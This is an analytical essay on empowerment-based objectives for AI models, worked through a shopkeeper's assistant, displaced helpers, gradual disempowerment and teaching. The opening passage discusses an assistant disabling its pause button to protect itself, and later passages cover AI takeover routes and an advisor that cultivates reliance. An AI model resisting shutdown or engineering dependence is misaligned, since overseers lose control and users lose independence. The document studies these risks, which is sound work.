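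They are undecided about whether resistance to being paused is a fault. They expect an assistant with their objective to protect its own existence and functioning, and they list this among mostly welcome behaviours. They also point out that it would refuse to be paused only when refusing increases aggregate human power. However, the assistant would be relying on its own estimate of that power, and they warn that a faulty model of the world could lead to wishful thinking. An assistant that overrates its own contribution by one bit will tolerate only about half as much pausing as it should.

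### How a selfish AI would behave

Cannell's comparison of selfish and altruistic machines rests on a list of four statements, at least one of which he thinks must be true:

1. In realistic environments, agents with different goals do not converge on seeking power.
2. An approximate drive for empowerment is of no use to an AGI.
3. An AGI will not learn models of itself and of others.
4. The only difference between an altruistic AGI and a selfish one is whose empowerment it maximizes.

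He thinks the first three are false, which leaves the fourth. In his account, both machines predict possible futures, find particular agents in each one, estimate those agents' empowerment from their state, and choose the course of action with the highest estimate. The selfish machine looks for itself and the altruistic machine looks for the people it serves, but everything else can be the same. He concludes that most technical objections to the altruistic machine apply equally to the selfish one, so someone who thinks the altruistic machine cannot work should not fear the selfish one.

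One reader asked in the comments why all four statements could not be false. Rejecting the other three does not establish the fourth. An AGI might have a drive for empowerment and good models of other people, and its designers might still be unable to make it serve the right people over the long run. Cannell acknowledges in his replies that identifying the intended agents seems to be much of the challenge. The argument supports the claim that the two machines would need similar parts more strongly than the claim that the altruistic one would be easy to build.

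Cannell concedes that the similarity also has a drawback. An altruistic AGI would seek power for itself at first, because it needs power to help anyone. Its plans would resemble a selfish AGI's until some later point, which depends on how far ahead each machine plans. People could not tell the two apart by their words and deeds alone, which he calls probably bad news. He suggests inspecting the machine's internal workings, proving things about its design, and testing it in a closed simulation where the divergence might show earlier.

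Whether the assistant cares about Mara's power or its own, its best first step is the upgrade from 64 results to 256. A selfish assistant would also carry out her orders for as long as it needed her cooperation. If the assistant disabled the pause button, she could not infer that it was selfish, because an assistant that maximizes Heitzig and Potham's objective would do the same once her reliance gap was large enough. She would learn little more from a working button, since a selfish assistant might leave it alone to avoid alarming her.

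Cannell sees little need for corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of correction, because he thinks it is useful only if the AI starts out with the wrong goal. He adds that an AI that truly seeks a person's empowerment will also want that person to have power over it. In Heitzig and Potham's model, that desire is limited, because power over the robot's operation is worth one bit per button and a large reliance gap outweighs it.

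Charlie Steiner also objected in the comments that an AI that only wants people to be powerful will oppose their using that power, because using it leaves them with less. Cannell agreed that long horizons favour saving over spending. He proposed that the AI learn people's values for short-term matters and maximize empowerment only for the long term. That would bring back some of the guesswork about what people want that the approach was meant to avoid.

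### When the assistant's power costs people something

An assistant may become much more powerful than the person it serves without intending to, which Heitzig and Potham call inadvertent power-seeking. They give the example of a robot that does research and tells a person everything it finds. If the person can't understand some of the findings, only the robot can use them directly.

The data-processing inequality prevents Mara's mediated control from exceeding the assistant's own control, but nothing limits how far the assistant's control can exceed hers. Suppose the assistant's research enables it to produce about a million results, or 20 bits, while Mara understands only 64 of them well enough to ask for them. Her total power is still 6 bits, and the measure does not reflect the imbalance.

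In a note, Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if people gain power too. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) asks under what conditions AI gaining power means that people lose it. He distinguishes power to do things from power over others. Illegitimate power over another person disempowers that person by definition, but power to do things doesn't imply that anyone else is disempowered. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more, and the cured patients can do more too.

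The usual case for expecting AI to seek power concerns power to do things, such as earning money or developing technology. Human disempowerment doesn't follow directly from this, and Bales observes that assuming it does confuses two kinds of power. The argument needs further premises about how AI systems would acquire their power and what they would do with it.

Bales considers two ways people could lose. AI systems might take control of people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. They might also acquire land, money or materials that people need, without controlling anyone.

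The route through control requires AI systems strong enough to overpower people, yet weak enough that human labour is still useful to them or human resistance is still dangerous. Bales calls this range of abilities the Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. The systems must also gain more from force than from trade, which is doubtful if people can retaliate with AI systems of their own.

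The route through resources is independent of that zone and depends mainly on whether AI systems have broadly scoped goals, which extend over long periods and large scales and can never be fully satisfied. Bales considers this an open empirical question. He finds the case for radical disempowerment fairly strong under the most extreme assumptions about AI, but considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

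An assistant that maximizes empowerment meets some of Bales's conditions but not others. Bales assumes that AI systems will have no concern for human flourishing, whereas this assistant is rewarded only if the person it serves can attain more, so it has no reason to deprive Mara of money or tools that she uses. Its goal is still broadly scoped, because another bit of empowerment always counts as an improvement and the assistant may plan far ahead. Heitzig and Potham's system maximizes only softly, which means it sometimes takes actions other than the one it estimates to be best. This makes the goal less ambitious but sets no upper limit.

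People outside the assistant's objective have no such protection. If the assistant serves only Mara, a rival shopkeeper faces the situation Bales describes, in which a capable system does not account for the rival's interests. The bystanders in Yang and colleagues' study lost power this way. Heitzig and Potham's objective covers a whole population and gives the most weight to those with the least power, so whoever defines that population also decides who is protected.

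Bales also describes a loss that Mara's score would not show. He imagines people keeping most of Earth's resources and living well while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy and shape civilization there. Nobody's daily life gets worse, but humanity has little say in how civilization develops. He calls this disenfranchisement and is unsure whether it should count as disempowerment. An assistant with 20 bits serving a person with 6 resembles this on a small scale. Whether the imbalance matters depends partly on whether the assistant could use the other 14 bits against her, and a measure that assumes the assistant is obedient does not account for that possibility.

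The pause button is a harder case for his distinction. When the assistant disables it, it takes a choice away from Mara to leave her with more choices overall. Bales mentions a view that power over someone is not domination if it is used for that person's benefit, and the assistant would pass this test by its own reckoning. His example of harmless power over others is a basketball coach who runs a team for the good of its players. But the players have consented to the coach's authority, while Mara has not consented to losing the button.

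An assistant can also gain power merely by being relied on, without money, land or new abilities. Oberman models an advisor that can only talk. At each step, a person follows its advice with probability ε and otherwise acts as they would have done anyway. Advice that encourages reliance raises ε, and disuse lowers it:

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where δ is the rate at which reliance fades and η is the strength of the encouragement. If reliance fades by 5 per cent a step and the advisor encourages it at a rate of 20 per cent, ε climbs from zero toward 0.8. Oberman calls this growth the advisor's analogue of acquiring resources, because influence gained now makes it easier to gain more later.

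Oberman's advisor earns a reward for approval in each round. It encourages reliance only if it plans far enough ahead for the later gain in reward to outweigh the initial loss. In one worked example, the best policy never encourages reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen, although the reward is the same. Clearing the advisor's influence often enough removes this incentive.

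Oberman measures a person's power by what the person can guarantee whatever the advisor says. On that measure, growing reliance can only reduce the person's power, provided that the advisor can recommend anything the person might do. On a measure that assumes an obedient assistant, growing reliance increases the person's power instead. Suppose that when Mara wants one of the 48 results that only the assistant can produce, she remembers to ask for it half the time. Heitzig and Potham's sum is then 16 + 48 × ¼ = 28, which gives her about 4.8 bits. If the assistant gets her into the habit of always asking, she has 6 bits, so the assistant gains 1.2 bits by making her rely on it more.

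## How other tools, providers and human helpers are displaced

An assistant whose objective is Mara's total power generally can't raise its score by driving her bookkeeper away. Mara is free not to call on him, so losing him either reduces the outcomes within her reach or leaves them unchanged. Heitzig and Potham build this into their measure by requiring that a person's power rise whenever any goal becomes easier to attain. If the objective rewarded the reliance gap itself, the assistant could raise its score by driving him away.

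This argument assumes that Mara makes the best use of what she has, whereas effective empowerment depends on her actual habits. Suppose that half the time she leaves the month-end close to her bookkeeper, who always does it the same way, and otherwise gives each of the assistant's 64 orders equally often. She scores about 3.9 bits. If he left and she gave the 64 orders equally often every month, she would score 6 bits. His departure would gain the assistant about two bits, although Mara could do nothing new.

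Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for mistakes, which creates a smaller exception. The error-prone Mara of the earlier menu example had about 4.04 bits when choosing among 64 results. If her bookkeeper's 16 services appear on the same menu as duplicate items, she has 80 items to confuse, and her total falls to 4.00 bits. But the assistant could restore the original total by listing each result once, without displacing the bookkeeper.

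An alternative to the assistant can disappear even when the objective doesn't reward removing it. It may overlap with what the assistant does, compete with the assistant for resources, or close because too few people use it.

### Overlap

If the bookkeeper leaves, Mara's total power stays at 6 bits because the assistant can deliver everything he can, but her fallback power drops from 4 bits to 2. An assistant that measures only total power detects no loss.

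He adds little to her empowerment even if he can do something that the assistant can't. Suppose he alone can persuade an old supplier to extend credit, which gives Mara a 65th outcome. Losing him then reduces her empowerment by log2 65 − log2 64, or about 0.02 bits. In general, a helper who adds m outcomes to the N that she would have anyway is worth log2(1 + m/N) bits, so his value shrinks as the assistant improves. If the assistant could produce 256 outcomes, the same service would be worth less than 0.006 bits. Measured by fallback power, he is still worth about 2 bits.

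An assistant with this objective therefore has no reason to push the bookkeeper out and almost no reason to keep him. If he needed help to stay in business, even a small reduction in Mara's total would outweigh the benefit of helping him.

Yang and colleagues observed a similar indifference in a simulated grid where a bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box that the assistant could have moved at any time. The assistant learned to leave the box in place because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. Yang and colleagues call this disempowerment by omission. Although the bystander wasn't a helper, the assistant likewise had no reason to act.

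### Competition for resources

Now suppose the bookkeeper's salary could buy enough computing power to double the assistant's outcomes from 64 to 128. Replacing him with that computing power would raise Mara's total by one bit.

| | Total power | Fallback power | Reliance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper stays | 6 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| He leaves | 6 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| He leaves and his salary buys computing power | 7 bits | 2 bits | 5 bits |

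Switching to the assistant can increase the number of outcomes even if it adds far less than a doubling. If the bookkeeper provides a 65th outcome and the assistant would provide two new ones in his place, the total rises from 65 to 66. An assistant that controls the budget, or only advises on it, will favour the switch whenever the money buys more new outcomes than would be lost with the bookkeeper.

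Heitzig and Potham's full objective could prevent this, because it also counts the bookkeeper's power. The penalty of 2^(−I) applies to each person, and the assistant tries to keep the sum small. Suppose the bookkeeper has 5 bits. Raising Mara from 6 bits to 7 lowers the sum by 1/128, which offsets a loss to him of only about 0.32 bits. If losing the job would reduce his power by a whole bit, no gain for Mara could make up for it.

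However, this protects the bookkeeper's own options, not his usefulness to Mara. A pension or an assistant of his own might restore his 5 bits. He could then retire without lowering the aggregate, but Mara's fallback power would still be 2 bits.

Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, and tested it on 106 layouts in which serving the user alone had disempowered the bystander. The bystander gained power in 52 per cent of these layouts and saw no significant change in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. Yang and colleagues add that there is no agreed way to weight different people's empowerment.

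Myrient, a free archive of more than 390 terabytes of video games, is a possible real case of competition for resources. Time Extension's *This Is What AI And Greed Does* (2026) reported that it would close in March 2026. Its operator was paying over $6,000 a month of his own money, and blamed a shortage of funds, users who put its files behind paid download tools, and the rising price of memory and storage. The headline quotes a complaint that blames AI, but hardware prices were only one of the three causes. Volunteers had saved a copy of the whole archive by March, according to Time Extension. A bookkeeper's experience takes years to replace, much longer than the few weeks volunteers need to copy files.

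### Disuse and switching costs

Mara can lose her bookkeeper even if she keeps using him. Suppose his practice costs $6,000 a month to run and 20 clients split the cost equally, at $300 each. None of them would pay more than $400. If five clients move to AI assistants, the other fifteen pay $400 each and the practice survives. If a sixth leaves, each share rises to about $429, so the practice closes and the remaining fourteen clients lose their bookkeeper, even though each client who left may have gained total power by leaving.

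Expected disuse can have the same effect. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in human abilities that they expect machines to replace. Fewer people train as bookkeepers, good ones become harder to find, and the assistant becomes more necessary even if it has not improved. If Mara also lost her own skills, the problem would be worse.

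Economists have long studied a related process among ordinary products. A switching cost is the money, time or effort a customer needs to change supplier. A customer or a whole market is locked in when these costs tie it to an earlier choice. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain that lock-in keeps customers from moving when a better supplier appears and gives their current supplier power over them. Network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it, can lock in a market in the same way.

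Suppose two equally good assistants each cost $100 a month, and moving Mara's records and standing instructions from one to the other would cost her $1,200. If she looks a year ahead, her current supplier can raise its price to almost $200 a month before she gains by leaving. Suppliers foresee this, so they compete for new customers with low introductory prices. Farrell and Klemperer note that this early competition can adequately replace ordinary competition and can even be fiercer. Mara might therefore pay no more over the whole period than she would without lock-in.

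That is reassuring about her bills, but it doesn't improve her fallback power, because a first-year discount won't bring the bookkeeper back in the third year.

An assistant also becomes harder to leave the longer someone uses it. In the first week, Mara could return to her bookkeeper the next morning. After two years, he has given her place to another client, and her records are in a format that only the assistant handles well. She now can't do without the assistant, even if it is no better than when she started.

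Heitzig and Potham's discount for delay can measure this loss in bits. Suppose the assistant vanishes and Mara can do her own 4 things immediately, but must find a new bookkeeper before she can attain the other 12 outcomes. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day and ζ = 2, a search of 30 days leaves her with about 3.4 bits, and a search of 90 days leaves her with about 2.6. If nobody is left to hire, she has 2. A figure of 4 bits is therefore correct only if the bookkeeper is still there and ready to work.

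An assistant that maximizes total power has no direct reason to make switching harder, because Mara would still have 6 bits if she moved to an equally capable rival. But the company that sells the assistant profits when switching is hard, and it also decides how easily she can export her records.

Lock-in can also have little to do with which product is better. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railway gauges, the distance between the rails. Parliament settled Britain's dispute over gauges with the Gauge Act of 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped a single gauge replace more than twenty incompatible ones. Political decisions can therefore create lock-in and can also end it, for instance by requiring suppliers to make records portable.

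### Online communities

On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, a website for people who reverse-engineer video games, announced that it was closing. Decompilation means reconstructing readable source code from a finished game, which used to take a group of volunteers years for a game of moderate size. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reported that the site's administrator, who uses the name Encounter, considered the community side of decompilation "broken" by AI.

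Encounter's complaint is about how people used AI on the projects, which were open to everyone. Some people took unfinished projects, completed them with AI and released the results separately, contributing little to the original. The site displayed each project's progress as a percentage, which had motivated volunteers when every fraction of a percent took real effort. Encounter said this had become "a hollow numbers game" for people who only wanted to see the figure rise.

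According to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter did not see AI itself as the main problem and thought proper use could speed up the work considerably. The volunteers also wanted to understand how the games worked, whereas many people making quick AI versions did not understand the code at all. McClure (2026) reported that some other decompilation communities had given up altogether, in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*.

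Unlike the bookkeeper, who loses clients, the volunteers still had people using their code, but fewer of those people were giving anything back. Total power probably rose, since anyone with an AI subscription can now produce a basic version of a game that runs on a new machine. But people without AI lost a place to find collaborators, and empowerment measures would register that loss only as a change in fallback power. The evidence is mostly one administrator's account, however, and the projects listed in the index may have continued after it closed.

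Researchers have better measurements for question-and-answer sites. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms*, studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public. They compared it with Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, whose questions ChatGPT answered poorly at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to these sites.

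The decline in Stack Overflow posts was similar among experienced and inexperienced users, and the quality of posts did not change significantly, so the site was losing more than beginners' questions. An answer on Stack Overflow helps everyone who later searches for it, but a programmer who asks an assistant gets the answer in private. People who never use an assistant therefore also lose answers they could have found. The old answers remain online, but they are less useful for newer software.

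### When a model disappears

A sudden withdrawal shows how much people can still do without an assistant. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries, using data on more than 8,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

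The recovery does not prove that the programmers could manage without ChatGPT, because some people had probably regained access to it. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a marked rise in the use of tools for getting around internet blocks. In their later study of more than 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks.

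ChatGPT was also only four months old when it was banned. Its users had worked without it the previous autumn and could still turn to their colleagues and reference sites. The ban is therefore weak evidence about what would happen after years of use, once some of those alternatives were gone.

A more recent withdrawal involved much stronger systems. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). A user can thus lose an assistant for reasons unrelated to its performance or to anything the user did.

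How much such a user loses depends on what else is available. If Mara could switch to an older model that delivers 48 of the 64 outcomes, she would still have about 5.6 bits. If the withdrawal covered every assistant she could use, she would have only her fallback power. A second AI supplier protects her if one company fails, but much less against an order or a technical fault that affects every supplier.

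### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to whole societies. They claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. If AI takes over the work, that dependence ends, and people also become less able to steer these systems deliberately.

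For over a century, about 60 per cent of US national output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of that output. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If machines do that work, workers lose their income and the ability to bargain by going on strike. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose to competitors that don't, so even a reluctant owner comes under pressure to hand decisions over to machines.

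The argument about states is similar. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to do either. Its citizens are like the bookkeeper in the shop. Their contribution overlaps with what machines provide, so the system loses little by doing without them.

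All of this could happen without AI systems disobeying or conspiring. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people remain rich but lose influence over the economy, and a severe one, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. They think the process could become permanent and even lead to extinction. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

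The economist Tyler Cowen objects that people will own AI systems and therefore control them. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replies that many owners will let their systems run autonomously, because owners who insist on approving every decision will fall behind. This reply is convincing where the fastest competitor wins, but less so where the law can require all competitors to have a human decide. Thezvi doubts that governments could enforce such rules across borders. He is also less convinced than Kulveit and colleagues that taxation secures representation, and puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or withhold their work.

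Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose work or influence also organize. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička adds that countries will probably develop differently because their laws and institutions differ, which makes a uniform, worldwide loss of influence less likely.

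This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect people to prevent it. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Resistance would therefore have the best chance early, before the alternatives to AI have closed.

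Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate decisions may keep the right to take them back, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They define disempowerment as permanent only when no realistic means of restoring human influence remains. Mara's right to dismiss the assistant is of little use if the last bookkeeper in town has retired and nobody has trained to replace him.

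## Teaching a person versus doing the task for them

Mara would need less outside help if she could do more herself, and an assistant that can run most of her shop could presumably teach her to run some of it. But an assistant that maximizes her total power has a reason to teach her only if the lessons let her achieve more while the assistant is present, and many useful lessons would not do that.

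### Skills that replace the assistant and skills that complement it

Suppose the assistant teaches Mara four more jobs, so that she can achieve 8 outcomes alone instead of 4. Her unaided power rises from 2 bits to 3. But the assistant could already deliver all 8 on command, so her total stays at 64 outcomes, or 6 bits.

The lessons also take time. If a ten-day course delays everything else in the shop by ten days, and Mara's discount factor is 0.99 per day, she has 5.71 bits at the start of the course and is back at 6 bits when it ends.

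Learning a skill the assistant already has can still add a little if Mara does the job more reliably. In the earlier example, where the assistant carries out nine orders in ten correctly, she had 5.78 bits. Learning to do four of its 48 jobs without fail would raise that to about 5.80. A skill can also spare her a wait. If the assistant were a robot with many other customers, and each of the 48 jobs meant a 30-day wait, learning four of them would add about 0.06 bits. Both gains vanish as the assistant becomes fully reliable and always available, and software that can run in many copies rarely makes anyone wait.

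Lessons in giving orders help far more. In the earlier example, Mara had only 4 bits when she used the assistant for everything and gave the wrong order half the time. If lessons raise her success rate from 0.5 to 0.9, she has log2(64 × 0.81), or about 5.7 bits.

| What Mara learns | Unaided power | Fallback power | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four jobs that her bookkeeper also does | 2 → 3 bits | 4 → 4 bits | 6 → 6 bits |
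| Four jobs that only the assistant does | 2 → 3 bits | 4 → 4.3 bits | 6 → 6 bits |
| To give better orders | 2 → 2 bits | 4 → 4 bits | 4 → 5.7 bits |

The objective therefore favours skills that complement the assistant over skills that replace it. Complementary skills also become more valuable as the assistant improves. While Mara still gets half her orders wrong, as in the earlier menu example, lengthening the menu from 64 results to 256 would lower her power. Once she gets nine in ten right, the longer menu would raise her power from 5.7 bits to about 6.9.

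Heitzig and Potham mention a related incentive for their system to bring about situations in which people make better decisions. Teaching is one way to do that, but the assistant could also wait until Mara has rested, or check her orders. If it asks her to confirm each order, as in the earlier example, and her mistakes are random slips, she will get the right result about 98 per cent of the time, after giving eight orders on average. If we ignore the delay, that gives her 5.95 bits, more than the lessons did. The assistant has most reason to teach her when she misunderstands what an order does, because repetition doesn't help if she gives the same wrong order each time.

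Caosun and Aral's model of AI at work in *The Augmentation Trap* (2026) similarly splits the productivity gain from an AI tool into a part that doesn't depend on the worker's expertise and a part that grows with it. If the tool never fails, an employer who cares only about output has no reason to preserve expertise except to keep the second part.

### Time horizon and the chance of absence

Even a complementary skill pays off only later. Say that lessons in giving orders take up enough of Mara's time to lower her power from 4 bits to 3 while they last, and that she has 5.7 bits from then on. With Heitzig and Potham's penalty of 2^(−I), a course of n months is worthwhile if

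(1 − γ^n)/8 + γ^n/51.84 < 1/16,

where γ is the factor by which the assistant discounts each further month. This requires γ^n to exceed about 0.59. With γ = 0.99, the assistant would accept a course of up to 52 months. With γ = 0.9 it would accept four months, and with γ = 0.5 not even one. An assistant that cares only about the present moment never teaches.

Giving more weight to future months does not strengthen the case for teaching skills that replace the assistant, because those skills add nothing to total power in any month when the assistant is available. They matter only if it may be absent. If Mara has learned four of the jobs that only the assistant does, she can achieve 20 outcomes instead of 16 in a month without it, which lowers the penalty from 1/16 to 1/20. If the assistant is missing one month in a hundred, the average penalty falls by 0.000125, less than 1 per cent of the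 penalty in an ordinary month. The benefit grows in proportion to the chance of absence, so the lessons would be worthwhile if the assistant were absent often enough.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, study the same trade-off for employers. In their two-period model, a firm decides how much work to route through a worker who is less productive than its AI. Routing more work through the worker lowers output now but builds skill for the next period. If workers can't change jobs, the firm values that skill only as a fallback for when the AI fails. It routes the most work through the least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn.

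Singh and colleagues separate capability (how good the AI's output is when it works) from reliability (how often it works). A more reliable AI makes a fallback less necessary. But in their model, workers learn best alongside a system that usually works and occasionally fails, so the firm may involve them most when reliability is moderate.

The result changes if workers can move between firms. Firms that can't compete on pay may compete on the skills their jobs build, and they may then invest most in workers whose skill is already close to the AI's level. By analogy, the supplier of Mara's assistant might have it teach her because she would otherwise choose a rival that does. This works only if she values the skill and can recognize good teaching.

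A longer horizon solves only part of the problem. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) summarizes Caosun and Aral as finding that AI can leave workers worse off over their lifetimes when whoever decides on its use has a shorter horizon than the worker, or when the firm ignores what the worker personally gains from skill. An assistant that maximizes total power with a long horizon avoids the first problem, but it still ignores what Mara gains from being able to manage alone.

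Mara's skills may also decline if nobody teaches her. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person whose skill grows with practice and decays with delegation, and who delegates more when the AI appears to do better. Small differences in initial skill or reliance can decide whether the person ends up with high or low skill, and a more capable AI can widen the range of starting points that lead to low skill. If Mara's unaided outcomes fell from 4 to 2 in this way, her total power would still be 6 bits.

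### Would Heitzig and Potham's system teach?

In the conclusion of their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham state their intuition that the system would teach people useful skills, give them information and moderate their conflicts, but they don't offer a proof or simulation of this. In the next paragraph, they write that reducing people's dependence on the system would need a further tweak, such as having it assume that it may fail. The two statements are compatible if the "useful skills" are those that increase total power.

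For one person with constant access to the assistant, the intuition holds under fairly narrow conditions. The skill must let the person achieve something the assistant cannot deliver, or achieve a result sooner or more reliably than the assistant could. Suppose some suppliers refuse to negotiate with software, and Mara could increase the outcomes available to her from 64 to 80 by learning to negotiate in person. She would gain about 0.32 bits. If the assistant could use the same time to upgrade itself and increase her outcomes from 64 to 128, she would gain one bit, so it would choose the upgrade first.

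The assistant must also expect people to learn. In Heitzig and Potham's framework, people pursuing a given goal change their behaviour only when the situation changes, so the description of the situation has to include what Mara knows. Otherwise, the assistant will predict that she acts the same way after the lessons as before, and will treat the lessons as only a delay.

The case for teaching is much stronger for people who can't rely on the assistant. Someone it can visit only once gains one bit by learning to achieve 8 outcomes instead of 4, and the objective gives the most weight to people with the least power. So the intuition may be right about a village that a robot visits once a year but wrong about Mara.

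### Letting the assistant write the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies empowerment to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often begin well but then write past a point where the programmer had a decision to make. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable text and stop before the decision.

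To create training data, the method cuts each existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) after the cut. The assistant then learns to produce the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above 2^(−η), where the researchers choose the threshold η. With η = 0.32, the limit is about 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the combined probabilities are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.42, so the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

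The programmer's empowerment, measured as the mutual information between their next token and the text that follows, can't exceed the entropy of that token. Writing a predictable token therefore gives the programmer little control, and they lose little by leaving it to the assistant. But an unpredictable choice doesn't always give them much control, since the wording of a comment, for example, may hardly affect the program. Ellis and colleagues set the discount factor in effective empowerment to zero, so the objective doesn't count the long-term benefits of teaching the programmer.

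They first tested the method with simulated programmers. They trained three small language models as assistants, using attempted solutions to 4,138 competitive programming problems, and tested them on 554 others. When the model Gemma 3 simulated the programmer, the pair solved 17 to 18 per cent of problems if the assistant used Empower and 6 to 10 per cent if it used an alternative. When Llama 3.3 simulated the programmer, the pair solved 22 to 28 per cent with Empower and 10 to 20 per cent with the alternatives.

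Ellis and colleagues' headline figure is an average improvement of 192 per cent over a baseline. That average looks high, because only one of the six combinations in the full results improved by about that much over assistants trained to continue for exactly 20 tokens. The other five improved by 31 to 151 per cent.

They then recruited 18 people. Each spent 25 minutes on a programming problem without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant used Empower with a looser threshold of η = 4, and the other was the untrained model with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens. Most participants (78 per cent) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, against 333) and they were about half as long. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.2 per cent of the other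 assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

The study cannot show whether either assistant left people better or worse at programming alone, because the only round without help came first. A final unaided round on the same problem would have revealed little, since everyone had already attempted it three times by then. Measuring learning would require an unaided round on a new problem, preferably some weeks later.

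A language model decides which code is predictable, which creates a further difficulty for beginners. Code that an expert finds tedious may be code that a beginner needs to practise or could not have written at all. Empower leaves decisions to the programmer, which may help preserve design skills, but it takes over routine writing, which may weaken the skills needed for that work.

### Assistants trained to improve unaided performance

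Some researchers train assistants to improve what a learner can do afterwards. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving (2025)* describes a mathematics tutor whose reward combines a simulated student's success rate after the conversation with a score for teaching quality, weighted by a parameter λ. With λ = 0, only the student's success rate counts, and the researchers expect the tutor to give away many answers.

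Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trace this problem to the test, in which the student attempts the same problem again with the tutor's words still in view. This comes closer to measuring total power than unaided power. Their own test uses a new version of the problem and shows the student only its own side of the conversation. If the student's success rate rises from p to p′, the basic reward is (p′ − p)/(1 − p), so a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 gives a reward of 0.5.

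A small model trained with this reward alone still gave away the solution in 61 per cent of conversations, compared with 31 per cent under the full method, which also penalises the tutor for saying something false or handing over the solution. The student's gain was almost the same, 0.23 with the reward alone and 0.25 with the full method. Giving away the solution no longer increased the tutor's reward, but it didn't reduce it either, so training did not remove the habit. An assistant rewarded only for a person's unaided performance can therefore have no incentive to choose teaching over giving the answer.

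The experiment also shows the effect of a short horizon. Each conversation covered one problem, and the largest tutor stopped assigning independent work because that pays off only over several problems. The tutor asked the student to justify an answer more often, in 22 per cent of its moves, up from 9 per cent. But the student was a language model that did not change between conversations, and tutors that gave away the solution more than 80 per cent of the time still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14. Macina and colleagues therefore consider the simulated gain a weak way to rank tutors. It is not yet known whether people would learn more from their tutors.

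Tests with people come mainly from shared control, in which a person and a machine operate the same vehicle. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) ran a study with 50 participants in a racing simulator. Their system, Z-COACH, compares how a person drives with and without help and picks the skill (steering, throttle or braking) that improves most with help. The person then has full control of that input for five minutes while the machine mostly handles the other two.

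Everyone drove unaided before and after their training. Lap times fell by an average of 29 seconds for coached drivers and 11 seconds for those who had practised alone. Coached drivers also drove more smoothly and stayed on the track better. Yet participants rated the coaching as more challenging than ordinary assistance and no more helpful. If that is typical, training an assistant on users' ratings would do little to encourage coaching, and Mara might not choose the supplier whose assistant teaches her most.

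Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, put learning into the objective itself. Their system compares possible courses of action by the score

J = w1 × (average learnability) + w2 × (task reward),

where w1 and w2 are weights. The learnability of a situation is the reward the person can expect from there with assistance, minus the reward without it. This is a counterpart of the reliance gap, in units of task reward instead of bits. A small gap means that the person either copes alone already or does badly even with help. The system steers people toward situations with a large gap and reduces its help there, so that they practise where they have most to gain.

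The researchers trained simulated pilots in *Lunar Lander*, the game that Du and colleagues used, and then measured how well the pilots landed without help. Pilots trained with this system did better than those trained with other forms of shared control or with no assistance. The researchers then tested 60 people, half on racing and half on parallel parking, and compared the system with ordinary shared control and with practising alone.

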